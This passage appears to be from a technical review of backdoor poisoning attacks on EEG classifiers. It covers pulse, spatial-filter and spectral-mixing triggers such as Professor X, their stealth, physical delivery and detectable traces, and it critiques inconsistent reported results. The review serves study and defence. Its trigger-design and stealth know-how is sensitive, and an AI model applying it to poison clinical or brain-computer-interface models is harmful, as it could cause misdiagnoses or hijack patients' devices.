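Natural artefacts also vary. Blinks differ in amplitude, and the heart speeds up and slows down with breathing. Jiang and colleagues note that a trigger has to be more controllable and repeatable than an artefact. This regularity makes a trigger easy to learn, but it also works against the disguise because most artefacts lack it.

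### The narrow period pulse

The trigger in the first EEG attack, the narrow period pulse, switches between zero and a constant voltage. Four numbers define it: the period $T$, the duty cycle $d$ (the fraction of each period for which the pulse is on), the amplitude $a$ and the phase $\phi$, which delays the first pulse. For $n=0,1,2,\dots$,

$$N(t)=\begin{cases}a, & nT+\phi\le t<nT+\phi+dT,\\ 0, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

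In the main experiments of the 2023 version, Meng and colleagues used a pulse with a period of 0.2 seconds and a duty cycle of 10%, so it comes five times a second and lasts 20 milliseconds each time. At 128 samples per second, one period is $0.2\times128=25.6$ samples and one pulse is 2.56 samples. Each pulse can only change a whole number of samples, so with a phase of zero the five pulses in one second change 3, 3, 2, 3 and 2 samples, or 13 of the 128 samples on each channel.

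A repeating pulse is a sum of sine waves at multiples of its repetition rate, called harmonics. If $t_0$ is the middle of one pulse, then

$$N(t)=ad+\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{2a\sin(\pi kd)}{\pi k}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(t-t_0)}{T}\right).$$

The harmonics of the pulse above lie at 5, 10, 15 Hz and so on, with amplitudes of about $0.20a$ at 5 Hz, $0.15a$ at 20 Hz and $0.05a$ at 40 Hz. A 1–40 Hz band-pass filter removes the constant term $ad$ and rounds the corners of the pulse, but retains about 89% of the power in the fluctuations. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' observation that down-sampling and band-pass filtering did not remove the trigger.

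### Mismatches between training and use

An attacker who interferes with a device in use probably won't know when each trial begins. A repeating trigger reduces this problem, because a wrong start shifts the pattern by less than one period, here 0.2 seconds. Meng and colleagues gave every poisoned training trial a random phase between 0 and $0.8T$, so the models were trained on pulses in many positions. On all three datasets, with both traditional classifiers and neural networks, the attack success rate was much higher than the rate at which clean models misclassified triggered trials.

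Convolutional networks suit this method because their sliding filters can detect a pulse wherever it falls. Jiang and colleagues also used a pulse with a one-second period and a random phase in their transfer-learning experiments, so their success rates already reflect uncertainty about its timing.

#### Amplitude

Meng and colleagues expressed the pulse's amplitude as a percentage of the EEG's standard deviation, averaged over channels. They trained models with one amplitude and tested them with others. Larger pulses in either the poisoned training trials or the test trials raised the attack success rate. The two amplitudes did not have to match, and on P300 data, test amplitudes between 0.6% and 1.5% gave similar success rates.

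The P300 trigger was probably much stronger than these percentages suggest. A pulse with amplitude $a$ and a duty cycle of $d=10\%$ has a variance of $a^2d(1-d)=0.09a^2$. At an amplitude of 1% of the standard deviation, it would add only about 0.001% to the signal's power, which seems too weak for a network to learn. Slow drift probably dominates the unfiltered P300 recordings and inflates their standard deviation. The band-pass filter would then remove the drift but keep most of the pulse, making the pulse much larger relative to the remaining signal.

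#### Period and duty cycle

The researchers also trained and tested EEGNet, DeepCNN and the traditional classifiers with nine pulses, combining periods of 0.1, 0.2 and 1 second with duty cycles of 5%, 10% and 15%. A model trained on a pulse with one of the two shorter periods usually responded to the other pulses with those periods. Attack success rates were relatively low on the error-related and motor-imagery data when either the training or the test pulse had a one-second period.

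The harmonics may explain the first result. A 0.1-second period produces harmonics at 10, 20, 30 and 40 Hz, all of which are also harmonics of the 0.2-second pulse. The filter also blurs the shortest pulses, so changing the duty cycle acts partly like changing the amplitude. The one-second pulse gives the model fewer pulses to learn from, because it occurs only once or twice in a 1.3-second error-related trial, compared with six or seven times for the 0.2-second pulse. Jiang and colleagues succeeded with a one-second pulse on the error-related data, but its amplitude equalled the EEG's standard deviation. Meng and colleagues' main experiments on that dataset used amplitudes of 10–30% of the standard deviation.

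This tolerance makes the attack more practical, since a device that slightly distorts the trigger may still activate the backdoor. It also helps a defender, who could test a suspect model with an approximate pulse without knowing the attacker's exact one. However, natural interference is also more likely to activate the backdoor by accident.

### Re-referencing and subsets of channels

In the basic version of the attack, every channel receives an identical pulse, so subtracting the mean of all channels (common average re-referencing) removes it completely. With $C$ channels $x_1,\dots,x_C$,

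$$x_c+N-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}(x_j+N)=x_c-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}x_j.$$

The right-hand side is what re-referencing would give without the trigger. This holds for any amplitude, period or phase, because the trigger cancels out separately at every moment.

A disturbance that reaches all the electrodes equally, including the reference, cancels in the recording. An identical pulse can therefore appear on every stored channel only if the disturbance affects the reference differently from the other electrodes. Meng and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which the pulse enters only at the reference electrode and appears inverted on all the other channels.

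They also considered an attacker who doesn't know which reference the system uses, and tested a pulse on only some of the channels. If $K$ of $C$ channels carry the pulse, average re-referencing leaves $(1-K/C)N$ on those channels and puts $-(K/C)N$ on the others. With 10% of the channels affected, the pulse keeps 90% of its height on those channels and appears inverted on the others at 10% of its height. With 30% affected, the figures are 70% and 30%.

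The experiment added the pulse to random subsets of 10%, 20% and 30% of the channels. The smallest subset was about two electrodes in the motor-imagery data, three in the P300 data and five or six in the error-related data. Success rates were similar to those with the pulse on every channel, and sometimes higher.

Adding the pulse to fewer channels can work better, possibly because the networks' spatial filters compare electrodes with one another. A filter that learns to suppress activity shared by the whole scalp, much as average re-referencing does, would also suppress a shared pulse but let through one that affects only a few electrodes. The published test does not cover this explanation.

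Meng and colleagues also trained EEGNet on data with common average referencing, and the attack usually worked about as well as before. However, referencing weakened one trigger on the P300 data, a chirp (a sine wave whose frequency changes steadily over time).

### Other added waveforms

Jiang and colleagues compared the narrow pulse with a sine wave, a sawtooth and what they call a "random pulse". The sine wave and sawtooth had a period of one second, like the narrow pulse. The random pulse jumped irregularly between two levels and spent about four fifths of the time at the higher one. They scaled all three waveforms to range from 0 to the narrow pulse's amplitude and again poisoned 5% of the source trials.

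The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four datasets when the attacker chose trials at random. The second column gives each waveform's mean power in units of $a^2$, calculated from the waveform's definition and including any constant offset.

| Trigger | Mean power | EEGNet (%) | DeepCNN (%) | ShallowCNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow pulse | 0.20 | 82.8 | 68.1 | 27.0 |
| Sawtooth | 0.33 | 94.4 | 85.3 | 53.1 |
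| Sine wave | 0.38 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 66.5 |
| Random pulse | 0.80 | 97.1 | 93.0 | 83.7 |

The other waveforms were more effective than the narrow pulse in 35 of 36 comparisons across individual datasets and networks. The exception was the sawtooth against ShallowCNN on P300 data, with a success rate of 28.4% compared with 31.8% for the narrow pulse. The largest gap was on the first motor-imagery dataset, where ShallowCNN assigned the target class to 5.0% of trials with the narrow pulse and 84.6% with the random pulse. ShallowCNN's apparent resistance to backdoors therefore depends heavily on the trigger.

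The waveforms had the same peak height but different mean power, and attack success rises with mean power in all three networks. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one shape is easier to learn than another. Timing may also confound the comparison, because Jiang and colleagues describe a random phase only for the narrow pulse, and a waveform that starts at the same point in every trial would be easier to recognise.

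The researchers filtered the motor-imagery recordings to keep 8–30 Hz, which should remove a 1 Hz sine wave almost entirely, yet the sine trigger succeeded against EEGNet 98.3% of the time on the first dataset and 92.3% on the second. This suggests that they added the trigger after filtering, or that its abrupt start and end left traces the filter couldn't remove. If they added it afterwards, a sine wave picked up by the electrodes would perform much worse, because it would have to pass through the filter first.

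Jiang and colleagues kept the narrow pulse as their main trigger despite its lower success rates, because they wanted one that was easy to generate and reproduce.

#### A different waveform for each class

In their 2023 version, Meng and colleagues asked whether one model could learn several triggers, each leading to a different class. On the four-class motor-imagery data, they paired the narrow pulse with the left hand, a sawtooth with the right hand, a sine wave with the tongue and a chirp with the feet. They paired the pulse with "good feedback" and a sine wave with "bad feedback" on the error-related data, and the pulse with "target" and a sawtooth with "non-target" on the P300 data.

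Attack success rates were generally much higher than for models without a backdoor, except with the traditional CSP classifier, which again largely resisted the attack. The networks had to distinguish the waveforms to produce these results, so they had learned more than a general association between interference and one class. This control over the output would matter more for a device with several commands than for one with only a yes-or-no output.

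### Does the pulse pass for interference?

Meng and colleagues call the narrow period pulse "common interference noise" and compare it with power-line hum. They plotted trials before and after adding the trigger and judged that the poisoned ones looked like normal EEG. They did not provide recordings of naturally occurring pulses for comparison or ask EEG readers to find the altered trials.

The pulse resembles mains hum only in how it might get into a recording. Hum is a smooth sine wave at one frequency, sometimes with a few multiples, whereas the pulse produces a series of harmonics, most of them inside the band that EEG models use. With a period of 0.2 seconds and a duty cycle of 10%, the harmonic at 50 Hz is exactly zero, because each pulse lasts one full cycle of a 50 Hz wave. In Europe, where the mains runs at 50 Hz, this trigger would therefore contain nothing at the frequency of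 the hum.

Among the common artefacts, the heartbeat is a closer match, especially for the pulse that repeats every second in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Both have about the same rate and can affect many channels. But a heartbeat has a pointed shape, its intervals vary and its strength differs across the scalp. A pulse that comes five times a second would mean a resting heart rate of 300 beats a minute, which is impossible. A technician who saw this faster pulse might reasonably suspect a nearby machine, because some hospital equipment, such as an infusion pump, can produce regular spikes.

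Only the basic version of the attack, which adds the same pulse to every channel, can also produce a convincing pattern across the scalp, because a fault at the reference electrode has the same effect. Adding the pulse to a random subset of channels stops re-referencing from cancelling it but produces a less natural pattern. Blinks fade gradually with distance from the eyes, muscle noise clusters around the muscle, and a pop usually stays on one electrode. Equal pulses on a few scattered electrodes, with none on the electrodes between them, would be hard to explain as any of these.

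Liu and colleagues argue that the pulse is not stealthy because it significantly changes the EEG's spectrum, and that the sawtooth, sine and chirp are not stealthy either, in waveform or frequency. They say that real EEG trials occupy a limited region among all possible signals, and that adding a pulse pushes a trial outside it. They propose a rival attack based on the frequencies of real EEG, so they have an interest in showing the weaknesses of the older triggers. Their objection is still sound, because an artificial wave adds its own frequencies to the trial.

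The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the pulse may be hard to see in a single trial but fairly easy to find in a large collection. At an amplitude of 20% of the standard deviation, the middle setting for the error-related data, the pulse adds only 0.36% to the power of the raw signal, which a person looking at one unfiltered trace could easily miss. Across many poisoned trials, however, random brain activity averages out of the power spectrum while the evenly spaced harmonics remain. Randomising the phase wouldn't hide them, since a power spectrum does not depend on when each pulse occurs. A reviewer would still have to look at the right group of recordings to find the harmonics.

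### Triggers modelled on real artefacts

The narrow pulse resembles interference only loosely. A more deceptive trigger might copy a blink, a burst of muscle activity or a recording of mains hum. Several searches found no published backdoor that does this for EEG or related signals such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), but the searches were not exhaustive.

In the closest ECG experiment, the trigger was also an artificial wave. *SoK* (2024), a study of the security and privacy risks of healthcare AI, describes a backdoor in a convolutional network that classified single-channel recordings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other rhythms or noise. The recordings came from a consumer heart monitor sampling at 300 Hz. The trigger was a segment of a fixed-amplitude cosine wave covering 2% or 5% of the recording. In a 30-second recording, 2% would be 0.6 seconds.

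When 5% of the training set was poisoned with the shorter trigger, the backdoor worked on 97.67% of triggered recordings, with little effect on accuracy on clean recordings. When 1% was poisoned, the same trigger never worked. With the longer trigger and 10% poisoned, the success rate was close to 100%. Because the shorter trigger's success rate changed so sharply between 1% and 5%, a result at a single poisoning rate can make a trigger look either harmless or almost perfect.

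The ECG result doesn't show that an artefact-like trigger would work on EEG. A single-channel recording has no scalp pattern for a trigger to imitate, and a short cosine wave is not a typical ECG artefact. The ECG dataset also has a class for noisy recordings, so even a clean model learns to use contamination as a cue for classification. Most EEG tasks have no such class, so the model has to assign a contaminated trial to one of the ordinary classes.

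A copied blink would also be hard to use as a trigger, because clean trials from every class contain blinks. The attacker would need to add a distinguishing detail, such as an unusual shape or a fixed rhythm, which would make the trigger less like a natural blink. Muscle activity varies even more, and preprocessing removes much of the mains hum. These obstacles may explain why researchers have preferred artificial waves, although none of the studies compares the two approaches.

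### Delivery to real hardware

In the 2023 version of their paper, Meng and colleagues leave it to future work to deliver the pulse by electromagnetic interference. No one seems to have published a demonstration of a trigger reaching EEG hardware and activating a backdoored model.

The radio experiment described earlier, from *Brain-Hack* by Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023), showed that outside signals can enter EEG hardware. The researchers believe it was the first remote attack on an EEG device at the physical level. According to Xu, it worked on a research-grade, an open-source and a consumer device. The effect weakened with distance and obstacles. Armengol-Urpi and colleagues also warn that false signals could cause serious misdiagnoses in clinical EEG tests.

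Hossen, Tu and Hei studied how an attacker could physically inject signals to degrade the performance of machine-learning models that use EEG for tasks such as seizure detection and emotion recognition. This is closer to the backdoor scenario than control of a speller is, because it examines how a trained model responds to contaminated input. However, the aim was to cause errors, not to activate a planted response.

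A physical trigger would have to pass through the electrodes, amplifier and preprocessing and still activate the backdoor. The mismatch tests make this more plausible, since the backdoor still worked when the trigger's timing, amplitude and, within limits, period changed. However, Meng and colleagues tested these changes separately on stored data, whereas a signal sent through the air could arrive with all of them at once and with a different shape on every channel. The person's movements could also alter the signal from one trial to the next. An experiment with real hardware would need to compare a clean and a poisoned model on the same injected signal, because strong interference can change a model's output even without a backdoor.

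## Triggers built from spatial filters and real EEG spectra

An added waveform has the same shape in every poisoned trial, so a network can learn it easily, but a reviewer can also look for it. Several newer attacks avoid using a fixed waveform by altering the EEG already in the trial.

The pulse attack of Meng and colleagues sets $T(x)=x+p$, where $p$ is the same pulse every time except for its phase. In the newer attacks, $T(x)-x$ depends on $x$, so each poisoned trial carries a different disturbance, and averaging many of them doesn't reveal a common waveform. The network instead learns a regularity in how the channels relate to one another or in the strength of certain frequencies.

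Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in their defence study *Multi-Scale Shapley Adaptation Pruning*, explain why such changes are hard to see. An attacker can spread a trigger across many channels, and people are bad at judging a signal's frequency content by eye. EEG also differs between people and changes with a person's state, which makes a trigger harder to notice. But these arguments concern human inspection. A program can compute a spectrum or compare channels in a fraction of a second, so it may still easily find a trigger that people miss.

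### Remixing the channels

The trigger in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* is a spatial filter, a matrix $W$ with one row and one column for each electrode. Multiplying a trial $x$ by $W$ gives the poisoned trial $Wx$, in which each channel is a weighted sum of all the original channels at the same moment. The identity matrix leaves the trial unchanged, and a $W$ close to the identity mixes a little of each channel into the others.

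Suppose two channels read 10 and 4 microvolts, and

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.05\\ -0.03 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new readings are $10+0.05\times4=10.2$ and $4-0.03\times10=3.7$ microvolts. With $W=I+E$, where $E$ holds the small departures from the identity, the poisoned trial is $x+Ex$.

The same matrix applies at every moment, so the attacker doesn't need to know when a trial begins. The filter can't introduce a frequency absent from the whole recording, although it can carry one from the forehead to the back of the head. Average re-referencing, which cancels a pulse that is identical on all channels, removes $Ex$ only if all the rows of $E$ are the same.

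#### An optimised filter and a random one

The filtering study obtains $W$ differently for its two attacks. For evasion, the attacker optimises the filter against a model $f$ that someone has trained honestly. Liu and colleagues reproduce the objective, which in the notation used here is

$$\min_W\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\mathrm{CE}\big(f(Wx),\,y\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(Wx,\,x)\right].$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the true class $y$. Because of the minus sign, the optimisation favours filters that make the model misclassify the trial. MSE is the mean squared difference between the filtered and the original trial. It is zero when $W$ is the identity, so this term penalises filters that change the trial. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

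The backdoor version needs no optimisation, because training teaches the model to respond to whatever filter the attacker picked. Its $W$ is the identity plus random noise. The researchers applied it to 5% of the training trials in three datasets from different kinds of task and found the attack effective on all three. They describe both attacks as very easy to implement.

Their plots of waveforms, spectrograms and scalp maps show the effect of the optimised evasion filter. They don't show whether the backdoor is hard to see, because its trigger is a random filter, with no term that keeps the filtered EEG close to the original. How visible it is depends on how much noise the attacker adds.

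#### How a network could notice the filter

The filter $W$ changes the trial's channel covariance from $C$ to $WCW^\top$. Neighbouring electrodes record much the same activity, so certain weighted differences between channels normally have almost no variance. The filter increases the variance of some of these differences, and the spatial filters in a network such as EEGNet can learn to detect them.

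The clearest example is average-referenced data, in which the channels sum to zero at every moment. If the attacker filters the trial after referencing, the sum becomes $\mathbf{1}^\top Ex$, which is usually not zero. A network could detect this by weighting all electrodes equally, and a reviewer could detect it by adding up the channels.

Euclidean alignment, the rescaling step in the transfer-learning experiments of Jiang and colleagues, should weaken the trigger in some circumstances. If all of a new person's trials pass through $W$, their average covariance changes from $\bar R$ to $W\bar RW^\top$, and the aligned trial is

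$$(W\bar RW^\top)^{-1/2}WX=Q\,\bar R^{-1/2}X,$$

where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the aligned channels but not stretch them. Alignment thus removes the part of the filter that stretches the signal. Poisoned training trials mixed in with many clean ones would keep more of it, because they hardly affect the average covariance. The training and test versions of the trigger would then differ, though only an experiment could show how much of the backdoor survives.

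### Professor X: real trials as triggers

Professor X, an attack by Liu and colleagues, changes the strength of chosen frequencies on chosen electrodes. The attacker is a data provider who supplies clean-label poisoned data but doesn't help train the model. The method first picks the triggers, then chooses where to insert them, and finally mixes them into other trials.

To make the triggers, the attacker takes one real trial from each class, such as one happy, one neutral and one sad trial in an emotion task. In the training data, the attacker mixes the happy trigger only into other happy trials, which keep their true label. When the model is in use, the attacker mixes the happy trigger into any incoming trial to try to make the model output "happy".

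Matching the classes is meant to satisfy trained readers, since a seizure trial mixed with another seizure trial should still look like a seizure.

In *PoisonEEG*, Song, He and colleagues (2024) describe a version from the same laboratory that uses one trigger and one target class. They report that it was effective, stealthy and robust on emotion and motor-imagery data.

#### Mixing the amplitudes

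A Fourier transform rewrites each channel as a sum of sine waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall in time. Professor X changes only the amplitudes. Let $A_x$ be the amplitudes of the trial being poisoned and $A_t$ those of the trigger trial. The poisoned amplitudes are

$$A_p=\big[(1-\alpha)A_x+\alpha A_t\big]\odot M+A_x\odot(1-M).$$

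The mask $M$ is a table with a row for each electrode and a column for each frequency. It contains 1 where the attacker inserts the trigger and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The mixing ratio $\alpha$ (not the $\alpha$ in the filter objective) sets how much of the trigger is mixed in. An inverse transform then combines $A_p$ with the original trial's phases to produce an ordinary-looking signal.

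If a trial has an amplitude of 10 at one electrode and frequency inside the mask, and the trigger has an amplitude of 5 there, the mixing ratio of 0.8 that Liu and colleagues used gives $0.2\times10+0.8\times5=6$. A second trial with an amplitude of 3 at the same electrode and frequency would become $0.2\times3+0.8\times5=4.6$. Poisoning therefore reduces the difference between the two trials from 7 to 1.4.

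This narrowing suggests that the network learns to recognise amplitudes close to the trigger's value at many electrodes and frequencies together, where amplitudes normally vary a lot from trial to trial. A defender could also measure the narrowing, since the spread at those electrodes and frequencies shrinks to a fifth of its usual size among the poisoned trials.

Keeping the phase means that waves tend to peak where they did before, so spikes and other features stay roughly in place. Each amplitude in the poisoned trial may be realistic by itself, but no brain produced the combination, because half the electrodes carry amplitudes from one moment and the rest from another, while all the phases come from the trial being poisoned. Liu and colleagues' claim that the poisoned trial is real EEG because all its frequencies come from real EEG is therefore too strong.

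### The search for electrodes and frequencies

Liu and colleagues let the trigger occupy half the electrodes and a tenth of the frequencies. With 62 electrodes, there are about $4.65\times10^{17}$ ways to choose half of them, even before choosing frequencies. They could not try every combination, so they used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries an action, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well.

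A small network reads the trigger trial and gives every electrode and every frequency a score. The highest-scoring ones form the mask. The researchers then poison some data with that mask, train a complete EEG classifier on the result and compute

$$R=\mathrm{CA}+\lambda\,\mathrm{SR}+\mu\,\mathrm{dis}(F)+\nu\min(F).$$

CA is the clean accuracy, SR is the attack success rate, and $F$ is the set of chosen frequency positions. $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\nu$ are constant weights. After each score, the program adjusts the small network and tries again. At the end, it keeps the best mask it found.

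The term $\mathrm{dis}(F)$ is the smallest gap between any two chosen frequencies. It favours masks with widely spaced frequencies, so that a filter that removes one band can't remove the whole trigger. The last term, $\min(F)$, is the lowest chosen position, and favours masks that use high frequencies. For positions 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the smallest gap is 1 and the lowest position is 2. Positions 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 would raise the smallest gap to 2 but lower the minimum position to 1.

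The two terms therefore conflict, and the study's weights favoured spreading, because widening the smallest gap by one step counted 60 times as much as raising the lowest frequency by one step. The high-frequency term still seems to have had an effect. In plots of the seizure data, poisoned trials stood out from the clean ones without the term and nearly coincided with them when it was included.

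The trigger is harder to notice at high frequencies because EEG is weaker there, so replacing most of a high-frequency component barely changes the trace. However, much of what scalp electrodes record at these frequencies comes from muscle activity, so some of the "real EEG" in the trigger may be muscle noise from the one trial the attacker chose.

### How well Professor X worked

Liu and colleagues used one-second trials from three public datasets. SEED contains EEG from 15 people watching happy, neutral and sad film clips, recorded with 62 electrodes. BCIC-IV-2a contains EEG from 9 people imagining four movements (left hand, right hand, feet and tongue), recorded with 22 electrodes. CHB-MIT contains EEG from 23 young epilepsy patients. They used 23 channels from it and divided the recordings into four classes: before, during and after a seizure, and far from any seizure.

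As in the earlier pulse experiments, the researchers took all the poisoned data from one person and tested the model on another who was not in the training data. They repeated this with every pair of people in both roles. For CHB-MIT, they divided the 41,336 trials into ten groups and treated each group as a person. If one patient's trials landed in several groups, the CHB-MIT test was easier than the other two.

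Liu and colleagues built four comparison attacks because no existing attack offered stealthy triggers for several classes. The first fills the start of the trial with a constant value, the second adds pulses of different heights, the third shrinks the whole signal by a different factor for each class, and the fourth uses optimised spatial filters. The table gives the attack success rates for EEGNet, averaged over the target classes.

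| Attack | SEED (%) | BCIC-IV-2a (%) | CHB-MIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor X | 85.7 | 100.0 | 94.4 |
| Professor X with a random mask | 77.1 | 85.7 | 72.1 |
| Pulses of different heights | 77.8 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| Shrinking the signal | 38.5 | 86.5 | 54.7 |
| Constant value at the start | 38.2 | 82.4 | 54.9 |
| Optimised spatial filters | 33.4 | 24.3 | 25.0 |
| Guessing | 33.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

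Liu and colleagues use chance as the baseline, rather than a clean model's response to the same triggered trials. Professor X also did well against DeepCNN and an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads each trial in time order), with success rates between 82.8% and 100%. Only the pulses on CHB-MIT beat it, with 88.5% against DeepCNN to Professor X's 82.8%.

With a random mask, Professor X does slightly worse than the simple pulses on SEED, slightly better on BCIC-IV-2a and clearly worse on CHB-MIT. Most of the gain therefore comes from the search. Real spectra alone don't make the attack more effective, though they may make it harder to see.

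The search also had an advantage over the comparison attacks because it selected masks directly for their success rate. According to the paper's pseudocode, it calculated that rate on the test set. If the final results come from the same trials, they are too optimistic, since the winning mask will have been chosen partly because it happened to suit those trials. Choosing the mask on data from a separate set of people would have avoided this.

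Reinforcement learning took 2.5 hours for SEED, 1.8 hours for BCIC-IV-2a and 5.2 hours for CHB-MIT. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the better candidates, took 15.2, 10.0 and 30.5 hours respectively and did no better on any dataset.

#### Masks that transfer to another network

To simulate an attacker who doesn't know the developer's network, Liu and colleagues chose masks with one network and attacked another. In the worst of the 18 combinations, a mask chosen with EEGNet had a 75.9% success rate against DeepCNN on CHB-MIT, 6.9 points lower than the rate for a mask chosen with DeepCNN itself.

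Masks chosen with DeepCNN and the LSTM reached 81.3% and 86.3%, respectively, against EEGNet on SEED, and 94.3% and 92.6% on CHB-MIT. These rates are above the 77.1% and 72.1% that random masks achieved, so the choice of mask did carry over to EEGNet. The study doesn't report random-mask results for the other two networks.

#### The uncertain poisoning rate

The main results appear twice in the paper, once with a stated poisoning rate of 40% and once with 10%. An appendix lists results for eight rates and points to 40%:

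| Stated rate | Professor X: SEED / BCIC-IV-2a / CHB-MIT (%) | Pulses: SEED / BCIC-IV-2a / CHB-MIT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56.6 / 100.0 / 66.7 | 33.7 / 78.8 / 39.7 |
| 10% | 71.8 / 100.0 / 73.4 | 39.4 / 79.6 / 59.1 |
| 20% | 77.3 / 100.0 / 79.9 | 55.5 / 81.0 / 69.2 |
| 40% | 84.9 / 100.0 / 94.4 | 77.1 / 82.5 / 44.3 |

The 40% row nearly matches the main results for Professor X and the 10% row doesn't, so the 10% caption is probably a mistake.

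It is unclear what the 40% is a share of. Liu and colleagues define the rate as the number of poisoned trials divided by the size of the training set. But one person supplies all the poisoned trials, and in SEED twelve others supply clean training data after the test and validation people are excluded. If each person contributes equally, poisoning all of the supplier's trials would yield only about 8% as many poisoned trials as clean ones.

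The figure may instead be a share of the supplier's own trials, which would make the rate about 3% of the clean training trials for SEED, 7% for BCIC-IV-2a and 6% for CHB-MIT. The researchers could also have used several poisoned copies of each trial, which would allow a true 40%. At 3%, Professor X would need a smaller share of poisoned data than the 5–10% used in the earlier experiments, while at 40% it would need a far larger one.

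Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. Four tables that seem to describe the same setting, the pulse attack against EEGNet on CHB-MIT, give success rates of 81.0%, 44.3%, 70.4% and 71.0%. In the table on electrode numbers, Professor X's success rate on BCIC-IV-2a is 36.7% in all ten rows, including the setting where the main result is 100%. Each row is a separate experiment, so this looks like a copying error. On CHB-MIT, Professor X's success rate falls from 83.4% to 75.6% and then rises to 91.0% as the stated poisoning rate goes from 25% to 30% to 35%, so differences of a few points between attacks mean little.

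The safer conclusion is that the method can implant a working backdoor in these networks. It also outperformed the pulses at all eight stated rates on BCIC-IV-2a and CHB-MIT, and at seven of the eight on SEED. The exact numbers need to be checked by an independent study that states how many trials were poisoned.

### Several target classes in one model

Professor X is a multi-target attack, so the attacker can choose the output for each trial. *SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of attack on image models. For EEG, Meng and colleagues had already paired each class with its own waveform, while Professor X pairs each class with a real trial and a mask.

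The task is harder for the network, which must detect a trigger and also tell the triggers apart. The poisoned trials are also divided among the classes, so there are fewer examples of each. Averages can hide a trigger that often fails. On SEED, the pulses averaged 77.8% against EEGNet, but their rates for the three classes were 84.4%, 50.9% and 98.1%. Professor X's rates were more even, at 83.1%, 79.1% and 94.9%.

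With four classes, Liu and colleagues used a large and a small pulse in each direction, up and down. Against the LSTM on BCIC-IV-2a, the two large pulses succeeded 78.7% and 73.7% of the time, while the two small ones succeeded 32.7% and 28.2% of the time, little better than guessing. The network apparently learned to recognise a large pulse but not to separate the small ones.

The optimised spatial filters failed for every class, but this is weak evidence about the filtering study's own backdoor. Liu and colleagues adapted the evasion objective, which pushes a trial away from its true class without specifying a target class. Running it once per class produces several filters with the same purpose, and nothing in the objective makes them distinguishable. A different random filter for each class would have been closer to the original attack.

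Multi-target backdoors could also have a legitimate use. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company selling EEG data could plant different triggers in each customer's copy. If a model trained elsewhere responded to one customer's triggers, the company would know whose copy had leaked. A hospital that found such a backdoor in its model couldn't assume an attack, but anyone who knew the trigger could still manipulate the model.

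### Access and traces

*Spatialspectral-Backdoor* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also hides a trigger in the EEG's spectrum and selects the channels that carry it. It reports an average attack success rate of 97.12% and a clean accuracy of 85.16%. This success rate doesn't show that the attack is stronger than Professor X, because success rates also depend on the task, the poisoning rate, the number of target classes and which test trials are counted.

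Spatialspectral-Backdoor and Professor X both concentrate the change in part of the spectrum and on some of the channels, so it is worth checking both for similar traces. Choosing channels sensibly requires some knowledge of the task, whereas a random spatial filter requires almost none. The table compares that filter with Professor X. Liu and colleagues plotted Professor X's waveforms, but the other visible traces are deductions from the formulas.

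| | Random spatial filter | Professor X |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to prepare the poison | The number and order of the channels | Labelled trials from every class; for the search, similar training data and a stand-in model |
| Needed in use | The ability to rewrite all channels together | The ability to rewrite each trial, including knowledge of where it starts and ends |
| Waveform | Large artefacts leak into distant channels | Almost unchanged in the published plots; a small jump is possible where an altered trial meets the next one |
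| Spectrum | No new frequencies, but different strengths on some channels | Unusually similar amplitudes at the chosen frequencies across poisoned trials |
| Scalp map | Unusual relations between channels | Chosen electrodes differ from their neighbours at the chosen frequencies |

Blinks might make the spatial filter detectable. If the filter leaks 5% of a 100-microvolt blink from the forehead to the back of the head, it adds 5 microvolts exactly in time with the blink, at a place where blinks normally almost disappear. Quiet stretches of the same recording could look normal.

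CHB-MIT allows an even stricter check for Professor X. Its channels are bipolar, so each records the difference between two electrodes. Several channels form chains across the head, and two chains that start and end at the same electrodes must add up to the same voltage. Changing the amplitudes on only some of those channels generally breaks this equality. A reviewer can run the check on raw recordings, before anyone rescales the channels separately, without knowing the trigger.

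To trigger either backdoor, an attacker needs access to the live EEG as well as the training data. An attacker can prepare a pulse in advance and perhaps send it to the electrodes from outside, but with these two methods the disturbance $T(x)-x$ depends on the EEG at that moment. The attacker therefore has to read the signal and alter it before classification, most plausibly from inside the device or its software. Someone with that much control might be able to change the model's output directly, without a backdoor. The backdoor would still help an attacker who can reach the signal but not the classifier's output, for example through a compromised filtering library.

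## Measuring stealth with the pre-existing target-class rate

An attack success rate counts every triggered trial that the model assigns to the target class, whatever the reason. The model might have misclassified the trial anyway, or the trigger might have distorted the EEG so badly that any model would misclassify it. Both can happen without a backdoor, so the rate can overstate the effect of the poisoned data.

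To correct for this, researchers have to measure the pre-existing target-class rate, which is how often a model with no backdoor already assigns the same trials to the target class. The name is descriptive, and no published study seems to use it. Meng and colleagues measured the rate in their 2020 preprint and called it the baseline attack success rate.

### Four cases to compare

A full comparison tests both a clean and a poisoned model on the same non-target trials, with and without the trigger. The table lists why a model might assign those trials to the target class.

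| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Ordinary errors | Ordinary errors, plus errors that the trigger causes by itself |
| Poisoned model | Ordinary errors, plus accidental activations of the backdoor | All of the above, plus the planted response (the attack success rate) |

The clean model's rates with and without the trigger are both pre-existing target-class rates, so researchers need to state whether they added the trigger. The difference between these two rates is the trigger's own effect, and the effect of poisoning is the difference between the clean and poisoned models' rates on triggered trials.

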